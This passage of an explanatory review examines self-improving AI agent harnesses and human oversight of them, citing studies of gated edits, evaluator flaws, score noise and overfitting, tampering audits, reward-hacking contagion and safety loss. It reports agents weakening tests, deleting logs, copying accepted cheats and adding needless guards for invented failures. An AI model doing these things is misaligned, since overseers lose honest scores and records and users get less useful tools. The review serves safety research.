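Shah and Kathrotia compared this method with two others. In one, an unrestricted rewrite, an agent changed all four parts at once with no gate and no token budget. The other left the code unchanged and only added written rules for the model to read. All three methods started from the same 142-line harness and were developed with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last column shows the results when the stronger Gemini 4 Argon ran the finished harnesses.

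| Method | Held-out tasks solved | Tokens per task | Solved by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5%) | 114,800 | 4 of 40 |
| Written rules only | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 6 of 40 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 12 of 40 |
| Gated changes, one part at a time | 16 of 40 (40%) | 46,700 | 15 of 40 |

The unrestricted rewrite solved one more task than the gated version but used almost ten times as many tokens. It had raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and kept recent file and command outputs in the context at full length. A model rereads its history at every turn, so token use grows faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds the same amount of text, 28 turns use about five times as many tokens as 12. The measured token use was about four times that of the starting harness.

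The edit that the gate rejected, which raised the limit from 12 turns to 18, was a milder version of the same idea. The finished harness solved eight times as many held-out tasks as the starting harness within the same 12 turns, which suggests that the problem was a crowded context and not a shortage of turns. More turns had looked like an obvious remedy because most failed attempts with the starting harness used up all 12 rereading large files.

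The gate rejected the edit because the score on its 8 validation tasks fell and token use exceeded the budget of 110,000. The loop ran each task only once per edit, so a single task moved the score by 12.5 percentage points, and the drop could have been chance. Exceeding the token budget is the better reason to reject the edit. On the 40 held-out tasks, the rise from 2 to 16 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 17 and 16 is not meaningful.

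The two versions also differed in several ways at once. Besides its gate, the gated version had a token budget and was edited one part at a time, and its search used 100 trial runs, against 24 for the rewrite. An agent with instructions to save tokens might have produced a full rewrite that used few tokens. The experiment shows that the safeguards together reduced the number of tasks solved little or not at all, but it doesn't show which of them mattered.

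The written rules failed. The first rule told the model never to finish with an empty or untested change, but the share of attempts that ended that way doubled, from 15% to 30%, on tasks from a project that the loop had not used for development. In the gated version, code in the harness blocked such endings, and the share fell to zero.

### Why a harness should not control its own permissions, grading or logs

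Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a modifiable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs.

An improvement loop keeps changes that score well. Weakening a test can raise the score as effectively as repairing the program, often with less work, so a loop that can edit the tests will tend to find such changes, even if the agent has no intention of cheating.

The other protections depend on the agent's permissions. If an agent can grant itself the right to edit a read-only scoring program, the program is no longer protected. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require that a new version never have more access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. Otherwise, a series of small, individually harmless extensions could add up to full access.

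A person uses the logs to find out afterwards whether one of the other two rules has failed. If an agent can delete entries, a log that shows no failure is not evidence that the rules held. Audits have caught agents weakening tests and deleting logs. An agent may still keep notes for its own use, like the memory file in *Hyperagents*, but a person should not treat them as evidence of what it did.

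Models can ignore written rules, so the separation has to be enforced technically. The scoring program and the logs should be kept outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs, and the operating system should block any attempt to change them.

Even Xu, who wants to give the model "maximal freedom" over its harness, keeps the graders outside it, along with the interface that executes commands and records each run. The DGM's developers suggest going further, with an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. *Hyperagents* makes the main argument against keeping such parts fixed, treating the fixed evaluator and selection rule as limits for later systems to overcome. But it also accepts that keeping them fixed makes experiments safer and more stable, and that every real system has a fixed boundary somewhere.

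### What a fixed evaluator costs

Suppose the tests for the flight-booking program include a booking for 29 February 2100, because their author thought every fourth year is a leap year. The year 2100 is not a leap year, so a program that gets the calendar right will fail this test, and the gate will reject it every time. The code agent cannot correct the test, because the rule against tampering stops it from changing the evaluator.

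In SICA's benchmark on finding definitions, some of the correct answers pointed to libraries that were not installed. Robeyns and colleagues blame this for the low scores, which never went above 43%. An agent that repaired the benchmark would have helped them, but the repair would have looked much like tampering, since both change the tests and raise the score.

The formula for U has a stranger flaw. An agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets U = 0.5, the same as an agent that solves every task but takes the full 300 seconds and $10 for each. Nobody reported that SICA exploited this, and its designers may never have had to choose between two such agents. A loop with more rounds or a stronger model might have exploited the flaw.

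An evaluator can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The paper-review agents in *Hyperagents* learned to predict conference reviewers' decisions, including any shaped by prejudice. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that the system will optimise for such biases and may make them worse.

Evaluators go out of date too. Once agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the benchmark no longer distinguishes good changes from useless ones. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a company tightens its safety rules, archived versions keep the scores they earned under the old rules. The loop may then keep building on a version that would now fail, so somebody has to test the archive again.

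The separation rule allows all these corrections, as long as the loop under evaluation does not make them. An agent can report a suspicious test, as Cowork reported the theme bug, and someone outside the loop can decide whether to change it. After a change, earlier versions need new scores because the old ones are no longer comparable. The review and rescoring take money and human attention, which the loop was supposed to save. Checking the booking in 2100 only requires a calendar, but it is much harder to decide whether past conference decisions are a good standard for judging papers.

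## When a measured improvement is not a real one

Even with a well-chosen evaluator, a score can rise without the software getting better. Suppose that after a change to the flight-booking program, the share of successful test bookings goes from 81% to 86%. Four kinds of problem could lie behind the new figure:

- **Honest error.** The measurement or the diagnosis was wrong, though nothing interfered with it. The airline's server may have been slow on the day of the first test.
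- **Overfitting.** The change works on the test bookings but not on others, like the exception for 29 February 2028.
- **Harness tampering.** The change breaks an integrity condition, for example that the score on file is the score the tests produced.
- **Gradual loss of safe behaviour.** The program really does complete more bookings, but it has become worse at something nobody measured, such as asking customers before charging them.

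More or better tests can expose an unintentional error or overfitting. Somebody has to inspect the actual changes to find tampering. A loss of safe behaviour shows up only in tests of things the loop was not optimising.

### Scores that rise by chance

An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

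An improvement loop makes this worse because it tries many changes and keeps the best. Suppose a loop tests ten changes on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, none of the changes has any effect, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the ten changes will seem to gain about 2.3 points. With 50 tasks, the standard deviation is about three times as large, and the apparent gain is about 7 points. In auctions this effect is called the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the name to loops like these.

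*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found the same problem in actual loops. Individual selection steps identified the better version about as well as a coin toss, and most of the recorded gains disappeared on re-evaluation. The errors also accumulated, and by the final round the results of separate runs of the same method had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. Two teams could therefore use the same method on the same tasks and report quite different gains, even if neither made a mistake.

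Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they do not help when the tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Repairs to failures that never happened

An honest error can also enter earlier, when an agent decides what needs repair. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which the right choice was usually to repair nothing. A model read records of a simple board game and could add any of four parts to the player's harness. One was a guard against violations of a "special rule". In the main experiment, no such violation occurred, and a tag marked every move as legal.

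The experiment ran each of five models 12 times per condition. All 60 runs added the guard when the records contained a real violation, and none did when the moves were legal and unremarkable. But when a few of the games happened to contain a repeated square, 15 of the 60 runs added the guard and cited a violation that had not happened. The models probably made this mistake because repetition matters in some real board games.

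The invented failures depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought the count to zero:

1. The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Three other patterns, such as moves that shared a column, produced no invented failures in 180 runs.
2. Nothing told the model that the list of rules was complete. One sentence to that effect was enough to stop the error.
3. The instructions assumed that there were failures to remove. Neutral wording stopped the error too.

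Eleven of the 15 cases came from one model, GLM-5.1, and two models produced none, so 25% is not a rate to expect from models in general.

The results changed when the researchers put the models in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. Even with neutral instructions, 11 of 60 runs had the needless guard after four rounds. *Phantom Guardrails* gives the probability of having it after k rounds as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance of adding it in any one round. With the measured q of 5%, the probability is 64% after 20 rounds. But the four rounds produced 1, 7, 2 and 1 new cases, which does not look like a constant rate. Some models seem prone to the error and others not. If so, the total would level off well before the predicted 64%.

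The guard changed no outcome, and the score was already perfect without it, so the models were not gaming the score. The guard only made the harness slower and more complicated. Shah and Kathrotia list needless rules among five recurring failures of self-improving harnesses. One warning sign they give is a prompt that keeps growing without any gain on validation tasks.

In the experiment, a stricter gate solved the problem by accepting a guard only if the model cited a real failure and a program confirmed that the guard prevented it. With this gate, none of the 60 runs added the needless guard, and all 60 still adopted the two useful repairs. HarnessCompass similarly checks complaints against the record, but it uses a model to do so, and that model can make the same mistake as the one it checks.

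### Gains that do not carry over to other tasks

Suppose the score really did rise and would rise again on a second run. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide such a gain into three parts. They start from the original harness H₀ and the improved harness H₁ and build two more for comparison. H₀⁺ is the original harness with as much computation per task as the improved one uses, for example ten attempts instead of one. H₁⁻ is the improved harness without the shortcuts that an analysis agent has found in it. A person checks how the agent sets up both. With S for the score on the tasks used in the loop,

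- overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)
- extra computation: T = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)
- the remainder: G = S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

and the three add up to the whole gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀). G is an upper limit on the real improvement, since the analysis agent may have missed some shortcuts.

Of 25 tested combinations of model, benchmark and improvement method, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

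Overfitting's share of the gain, 54% on average, differed widely between benchmarks. It averaged 85% on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, but only 3% on SWE-bench Verified and a test of creativity. The 54% therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the study included. The study does show that a loop will find a shortcut if the benchmark has one. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions given to the loop, the same stock answer was available and correct, and all three improvement methods discovered this independently.

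Held-out tasks are the usual protection against overfitting, and they often reveal it. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and in 4 the new harness did worse than the old one. But held-out tasks can miss overfitting when the same shortcut works on them. In LiveMath, the stock answer was also correct for some held-out questions. One small model's new harness got all 53 of those questions right, but only 22 of the other 71. *Bad Genius* (2026) calls this kind of shortcut benchmark-wide, while a task-specific shortcut stops working on a new task. It recommends changing how the benchmark is run as well as the tasks.

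ALFWorld is harder to judge. One of its improved harnesses completed every task in the loop without calling the language model, using fixed rules about where objects usually are and what to do with them. Ding and colleagues count all of that gain as overfitting, and it is plainly not evidence of the model's ability. But a rule that tomatoes are likely to be on a countertop might be useful in a real kitchen, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the software is for.

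Choosing the final version by its score on a separate validation set did not reliably help, improving the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and worsening it in 6. The remainder G is not always a real improvement either. In two cases on SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed all of the gain to G, yet the new harness scored below the original on held-out tasks.

A gain from extra computation is real, but there may be a simpler way to get it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a harness loop with repeated attempts using the original harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Without access to the tests, the original harness averaged 68.2% across three models and the harness from the loop averaged 67.4%. Letting the model make five attempts with the original harness and choose the best gave 72.3%. On long games,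 however, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness on an equal budget, by 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set. These games have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback, so a loop has more to learn from them.

### An audit of harness tampering

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) classifies each case of harness tampering by where in the loop it occurs and which obligation it violates.

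They define the place as one of five functions. Execution runs a version of the agent, and evaluation turns the results into scores. Selection decides which versions to keep, recording stores results and decisions, and propagation passes code, records or memory on to later rounds. The obligations are conditions that must hold, and the examples here apply them to the booking program.

| Obligation | Example of the condition holding |
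|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score counts reservations in the database, not claims of success |
| Representational fidelity | The score on file is the one the tests produced |
| Procedural integrity | Every version goes through the same test procedure |
| Authorization and access | The code agent stays out of the held-out bookings |
| Protected artifacts | The list of test bookings remains as its author wrote it |
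| Provenance | The score filed under version 12 comes from version 12 |
| Completeness | Failed bookings count towards the average |

Real harness changes are not labeled, so nobody knows for certain which ones contain tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao therefore took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol plant one to five pairs of edits in each. In each pair, one edit violated a particular obligation, while the other was in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose but violated nothing. Because the same model wrote both edits, an auditor could not tell them apart by style. People checked a sample of the results.

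The researchers then gave auditing models two tasks, each with about 1,800 examples. In the first, the auditor judged a specified edit, and Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% correct. In the second, the auditor had to find the tampering within the whole change. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about a thirtieth of the cost. All the general-purpose models were much worse at naming the function and the obligation than at detecting that something was wrong.

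Luna then audited the published records of five systems: DGM and HyperAgents, which modify themselves; ADAS, which designs new agents; AFlow, which searches for better workflows; and ScientistOne, which does automated research without changing its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
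| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. To obtain it, Wang, Zhang and Shao traced each best agent back through its ancestors and counted the findings still present. ADAS's records do not show which version descended from which.

In HyperAgents and the DGM, some faults from the first ten iterations were still there after 80 to 100. This is expected when a loop copies its best versions, because a fault that raises the score makes a version more likely to be chosen, and selection does not favor removing faults that leave the score unchanged. The needless guards in *Phantom Guardrails* persisted in the same way. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, so they had less time to accumulate faults.

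The kinds of fault differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, although its agents could not reach the official evaluator. This is probably because the audit classifies code by what it does, and agents that can edit their whole program also write code to assess their own work. A fault in that code can mislead the next round of changes without affecting the official score. In the DGM, the largest share of findings, 30%, concerned recording, and in AFlow, 48% concerned provenance. An audit limited to weakened tests would therefore miss many of these faults.

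### How many of the findings are false

Luna's error rates make the figures in the table hard to interpret. Suppose an iteration contains n harmless edits, and each has an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^n.

Ten harmless edits per iteration would produce an apparent tampering rate of 48%, and twenty would produce 73%. About 15 would produce the DGM's 63.1% without any tampering, and about 29 would produce ADAS's 84.6%. A system that makes larger changes will tend to look worse, even if its agents tamper no more often than those in other systems.

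There are several reasons why 6.3% may be wrong for edits that agents make in ordinary runs:

- GPT 5.6 Sol wrote each harmless edit as the twin of a harmful one. Most ordinary edits look nothing like tampering and should be easier to clear.
- Some ordinary edits are harder. An agent may have a good reason to change how it computes a score, and the code alone may not show whether anyone allowed it.
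- The 6.3% counts only flags on the planted edits. Luna could also raise false flags on the many other lines of a change.
- Errors are unlikely to be independent. If Luna misreads a habit of one agent, it will probably misread it again in that agent's descendants.

The first point suggests that the true rate is lower, and the next two suggest that it is higher. The findings in ADAS do not look like independent errors. If its 1.12 findings per iteration had been distributed at random, about 33% of the iterations would have had none, but only 15% did. Perhaps the same fault recurs in most versions, or Luna tends to return one finding whenever it audits a change. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the rates in the table come from Luna's audits.

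The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. If Luna's measured rates hold and one edit in twenty is tampering, about 38% of its flags will be correct. If one edit in five is tampering, about 75% will be correct. The audit is good evidence that these systems' changes need inspection, but it is not an estimate of how often they tamper.

A finding also does not show that an agent meant to deceive anyone. The definitions refer only to observable differences between the old and new versions, not to the model's intent or to whether the change raised its score. A code agent that leaves failed bookings out of an average violates completeness whether it does so by accident or on purpose. The code may need the same fix in either case, but an accident is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere.

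### Cheating that spreads between agents

Faults can also pass between agents that work side by side. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule against special treatment to pass the faulty test.

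Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated when theirs did not.

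From the second round on, the agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents may have treated the label "accepted" as permission, or they may have learned how to pass from the teammate's code. Both seem to play a part. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat.

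In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated too. Catching a bad change in an improvement loop may therefore not be enough if later agents can still read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

The habit also carried over within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted then cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

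In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one of the experiment's two problems, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so contagion depends on the task.

The effect also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that also audited the self-improving systems. The effect appeared in all the OpenAI models in the study, but it was stronger in some than in others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The problems were also unusual because honest work could never pass. Agents have less reason to copy a cheat when an honest solution can pass.

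Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts the work.

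### Gradual loss of safe behaviour

An improvement can be real, honest and general and still worsen something the evaluator does not measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" and look for it in four things an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

To test the effect of memory, the researchers used a coding agent that summarises its past attempts into strategies for later ones. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and collected strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave it requests for harmful programs before and after it collected these strategies. The share it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights had not changed. Part of the drop in refusals may have come from placing a lot of coding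 advice ahead of each request, regardless of its content.

AFlow spent 20 iterations improving an agent's workflow for solving short programming problems, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It produced three answers and tended to choose the more detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the more dangerous one. AFlow had the lowest tampering rate in the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao, so a low tampering rate does not show that an agent is still safe.

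It is less clear whether reusing their own tools makes agents less safe. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks, in which they could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, but reuse may not be the cause, because the agents might have written equally unsafe code from scratch. Shao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves, and every model was less safe after training.

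The loss can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until it deteriorated at round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. Shortly before the deterioration, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to please customers. The exact timing is uncertain because the researchers tested the agent only every ten rounds, with ten requests each time.

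Simple countermeasures recovered some of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's workflow raised its rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. An acceptance gate could go further by testing each new version on a fixed set of harmful requests and rejecting any version that refuses fewer of them than the original did. This would have stopped both declines, but it would not protect behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

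## From mechanic to orchestrator: what the human still controls

A person still has to decide what an acceptance gate should test and whether the results are good enough. In the LightCMS loop, Radoff had little left to do except make decisions like these. His essay on Metavert describes the human as "more of an orchestrator than a mechanic".

A mechanic diagnoses and repairs software, while an orchestrator sets goals, assigns agents to make the changes and decides what ships. If a flight-booking program rejects 29 February 2028, a mechanic opens the code and corrects the leap-year rule, while an orchestrator gives the fault to a code agent and decides whether the repaired version is ready for customers.

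Many people who program with agents already work more like orchestrators than mechanics. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

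Microsoft uses "orchestrator" more narrowly, for someone who runs several agents at once on a shared list of jobs. It calls someone who hands a whole task to one agent a "director", which fits Radoff better. But control probably depends less on the number of agents than on how well the person understands what the agents did.

### In, on and outside the loop

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Morris (2026) distinguishes two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, try it and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces the code, tests and designs for that software.

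A person *in* the loop works inside the how loop, for example by inspecting every line an agent writes. A person *outside* the loop asks for a result and leaves the how loop to the agents. A person *on* the loop decides how the agents work by writing their specifications, checks and instructions. Morris counts these as part of the harness.

When the agent writes bad code, someone in the loop corrects it or tells the agent to correct it, while someone on the loop changes the harness so that it stops producing that kind of code. After the leap-year fault, for example, they might require a leap-day test for every program that handles dates.

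A mechanic is in the loop, while an orchestrator can be on it or outside it, with much less control outside it. Morris recommends working on the loop but also describes how a person might gradually leave it. At first, agents review the results and recommend changes to the harness, and a person considers each recommendation. Later, the agents also score their own recommendations for risk, cost and benefit, and those with certain scores are applied automatically. Morris expects that for routine work this may end up looking much like having no human in the process.

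### Five conditions for real control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective supervisor needs power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. For someone who supervises an improvement loop and wants to do it well, these come down to five practical conditions:

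- **Relevant information.** The person can see what changed and what the change affects. An agent's own account may not be enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful record of what it then did.
- **Competence to judge it.** *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who approves an agent's technical designs by their cost and schedule, without the engineering background to assess their security.
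- **Time.** The person can examine the change before having to decide, and is still alert enough to do it.
- **Power to refuse.** Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reviewer whose company always overrules a refusal is in the same position.
- **Ability to reverse.** A team can restore an earlier version of the booking program in minutes, but it can't take back wrong tickets so easily.

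A person who lacks any one of these can lose control while still appearing to have it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show how in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

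Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself.

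### One loop with the person in three places

Radoff read the agent's requests before passing them on. He expects that people may later review only the final output, and eventually only set the strategic direction. This table applies the five conditions to three versions of a loop that improves the booking program.

| Condition | Person at every handover | Person at release only | Person sets strategy only |
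|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Each fault report, patch and test result | One large combined change and its test results | Totals, such as bookings completed and money spent |
| Competence needed | Reading code and knowing the airline's rules | The same, for many changes at once | Choosing goals and noticing when a total misleads |
| Time | Little for each decision, and less as changes multiply | As much as the release schedule allows | Plenty, because decisions are rare |
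| Power to refuse | Any single change | The whole release | No single change, but the person can stop the loop |
| Ability to reverse | One change, before others depend on it | Back to the previous release | Hard to remove one change from the many built on it |

Having a person approve every handover gives the most control in principle, but approving many small steps can become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after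 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But the testers could see the command and refuse it, so asking people at every step is not enough.

Reviewing only at release lets a person set aside a morning for the job, but makes it harder to reject faulty work. The LightCMS release contained 13 new tools as well as the theme repair. Rejecting it over one faulty tool would have delayed the repair too, unless Claude Code had kept the changes separate.

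Passing tests can also make a release look better understood than it is. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) describes approving a feature for marking favourites after it passed its tests and seemed to work in the browser. A few days later, Osmani wanted to adjust the feature but could not explain how it worked, and had to go through it step by step.

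A person who only sets strategy controls individual changes indirectly, through the editable scope, the evaluator and the budget. This control can be real, but only if the agents can't alter any of the three. Mistakes are also hard to undo. If bookings begin to fail in June because of a change made in March, going back to the version before that change discards three months of good repairs.

The same loop can use all three arrangements. A person might read every change to how the program charges customers, check the search page only at release, and leave the spelling of error messages to the agents.

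### The compiler analogy

Radoff supports his prediction with the history of the compiler. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Programmers once wrote machine code, or something close to it, by hand.
2. Compilers took over that work. Grace Hopper's team built the first one in 1952, against sceptics who insisted that real programmers would always write machine code. By the 1970s almost nobody wrote business applications in assembly language, a readable form of machine code.
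3. People stopped supervising the new layer closely because they had come to trust it.
4. An agent that turns a request into code is the next layer of the same kind.
5. So people can gradually stop reading agents' changes as well.

The third step overlooks that programmers could stop reading machine code because they still had the source code, which stated exactly what the program should do. If they stop reading an agent's code, they have only a request in ordinary language, which is much less exact.

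The fourth step is the weakest, because agents differ from compilers in three ways.

A compiler is normally deterministic, so the same source code, version and settings produce the same output. A programmer who finds a fault can reproduce it, and a correction works for everyone. An agent may solve the same problem differently each time. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later.

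Like AI agents, human programmers are not deterministic, and companies such as Google rely on them but have another engineer read almost every change. This comparison is a reason to keep reviewing agents' changes.

The rules of a programming language settle what source code means, so a compiler's output is either right or wrong, whereas a request to an agent leaves gaps. Osmani imagines asking for GitHub as an additional way to sign in. The agent finds that the page has room for only three options, so it removes one that customers were using, which still satisfies the literal request. A detailed specification with good tests leaves fewer gaps, but somebody has to write it, and an improvement loop often starts with just a complaint.

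A compiler does not rewrite itself after each program it compiles. People release new versions, and a cautious team can keep using the old one. In the LightCMS loop, Claude Code changed the website software and not itself, so the comparison with a compiler holds fairly well. The comparison fails for *Hyperagents*, where the procedure that makes the changes can itself be changed, so a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

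Radoff gives a better reason for handing over control when he calls verifiability "the key enabler". Whether or not agents resemble compilers, people can safely read less of the code when they have good independent checks. This is a stronger argument for automating well-tested repairs first than for trusting a whole release on the basis of Cowork's own report, as Radoff did.

### How supervision changes with experience

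Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

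Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption. There are also several explanations for the rise that do not involve better supervision:

- A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. With automatic approval, the user has to interrupt instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid less attention.
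- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic mentions this possibility itself.
- Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a dangerous action. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

People may intervene less because the tool needs fewer corrections, not because they are neglecting oversight. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

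Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. The findings are based on self-reports from volunteers, and the associations were modest.

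The most common reason developers in the survey gave for intervening, named by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. People may therefore be getting better at keeping agents on task but not at preventing harm.

Anthropic's figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. They do not show that experienced users are better at directing their attention to harmful actions. Testing that would require comparing how many harmful actions new and experienced users let through.

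### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

Even a careful orchestrator may become a worse judge over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Computers did the routine work, and a human operator was supposed to notice problems and take over.

Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have lost some of the skill needed to run the process. Yet operators take over when the process is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than usual. They also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get it.

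Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly tell which of its decisions are wrong.

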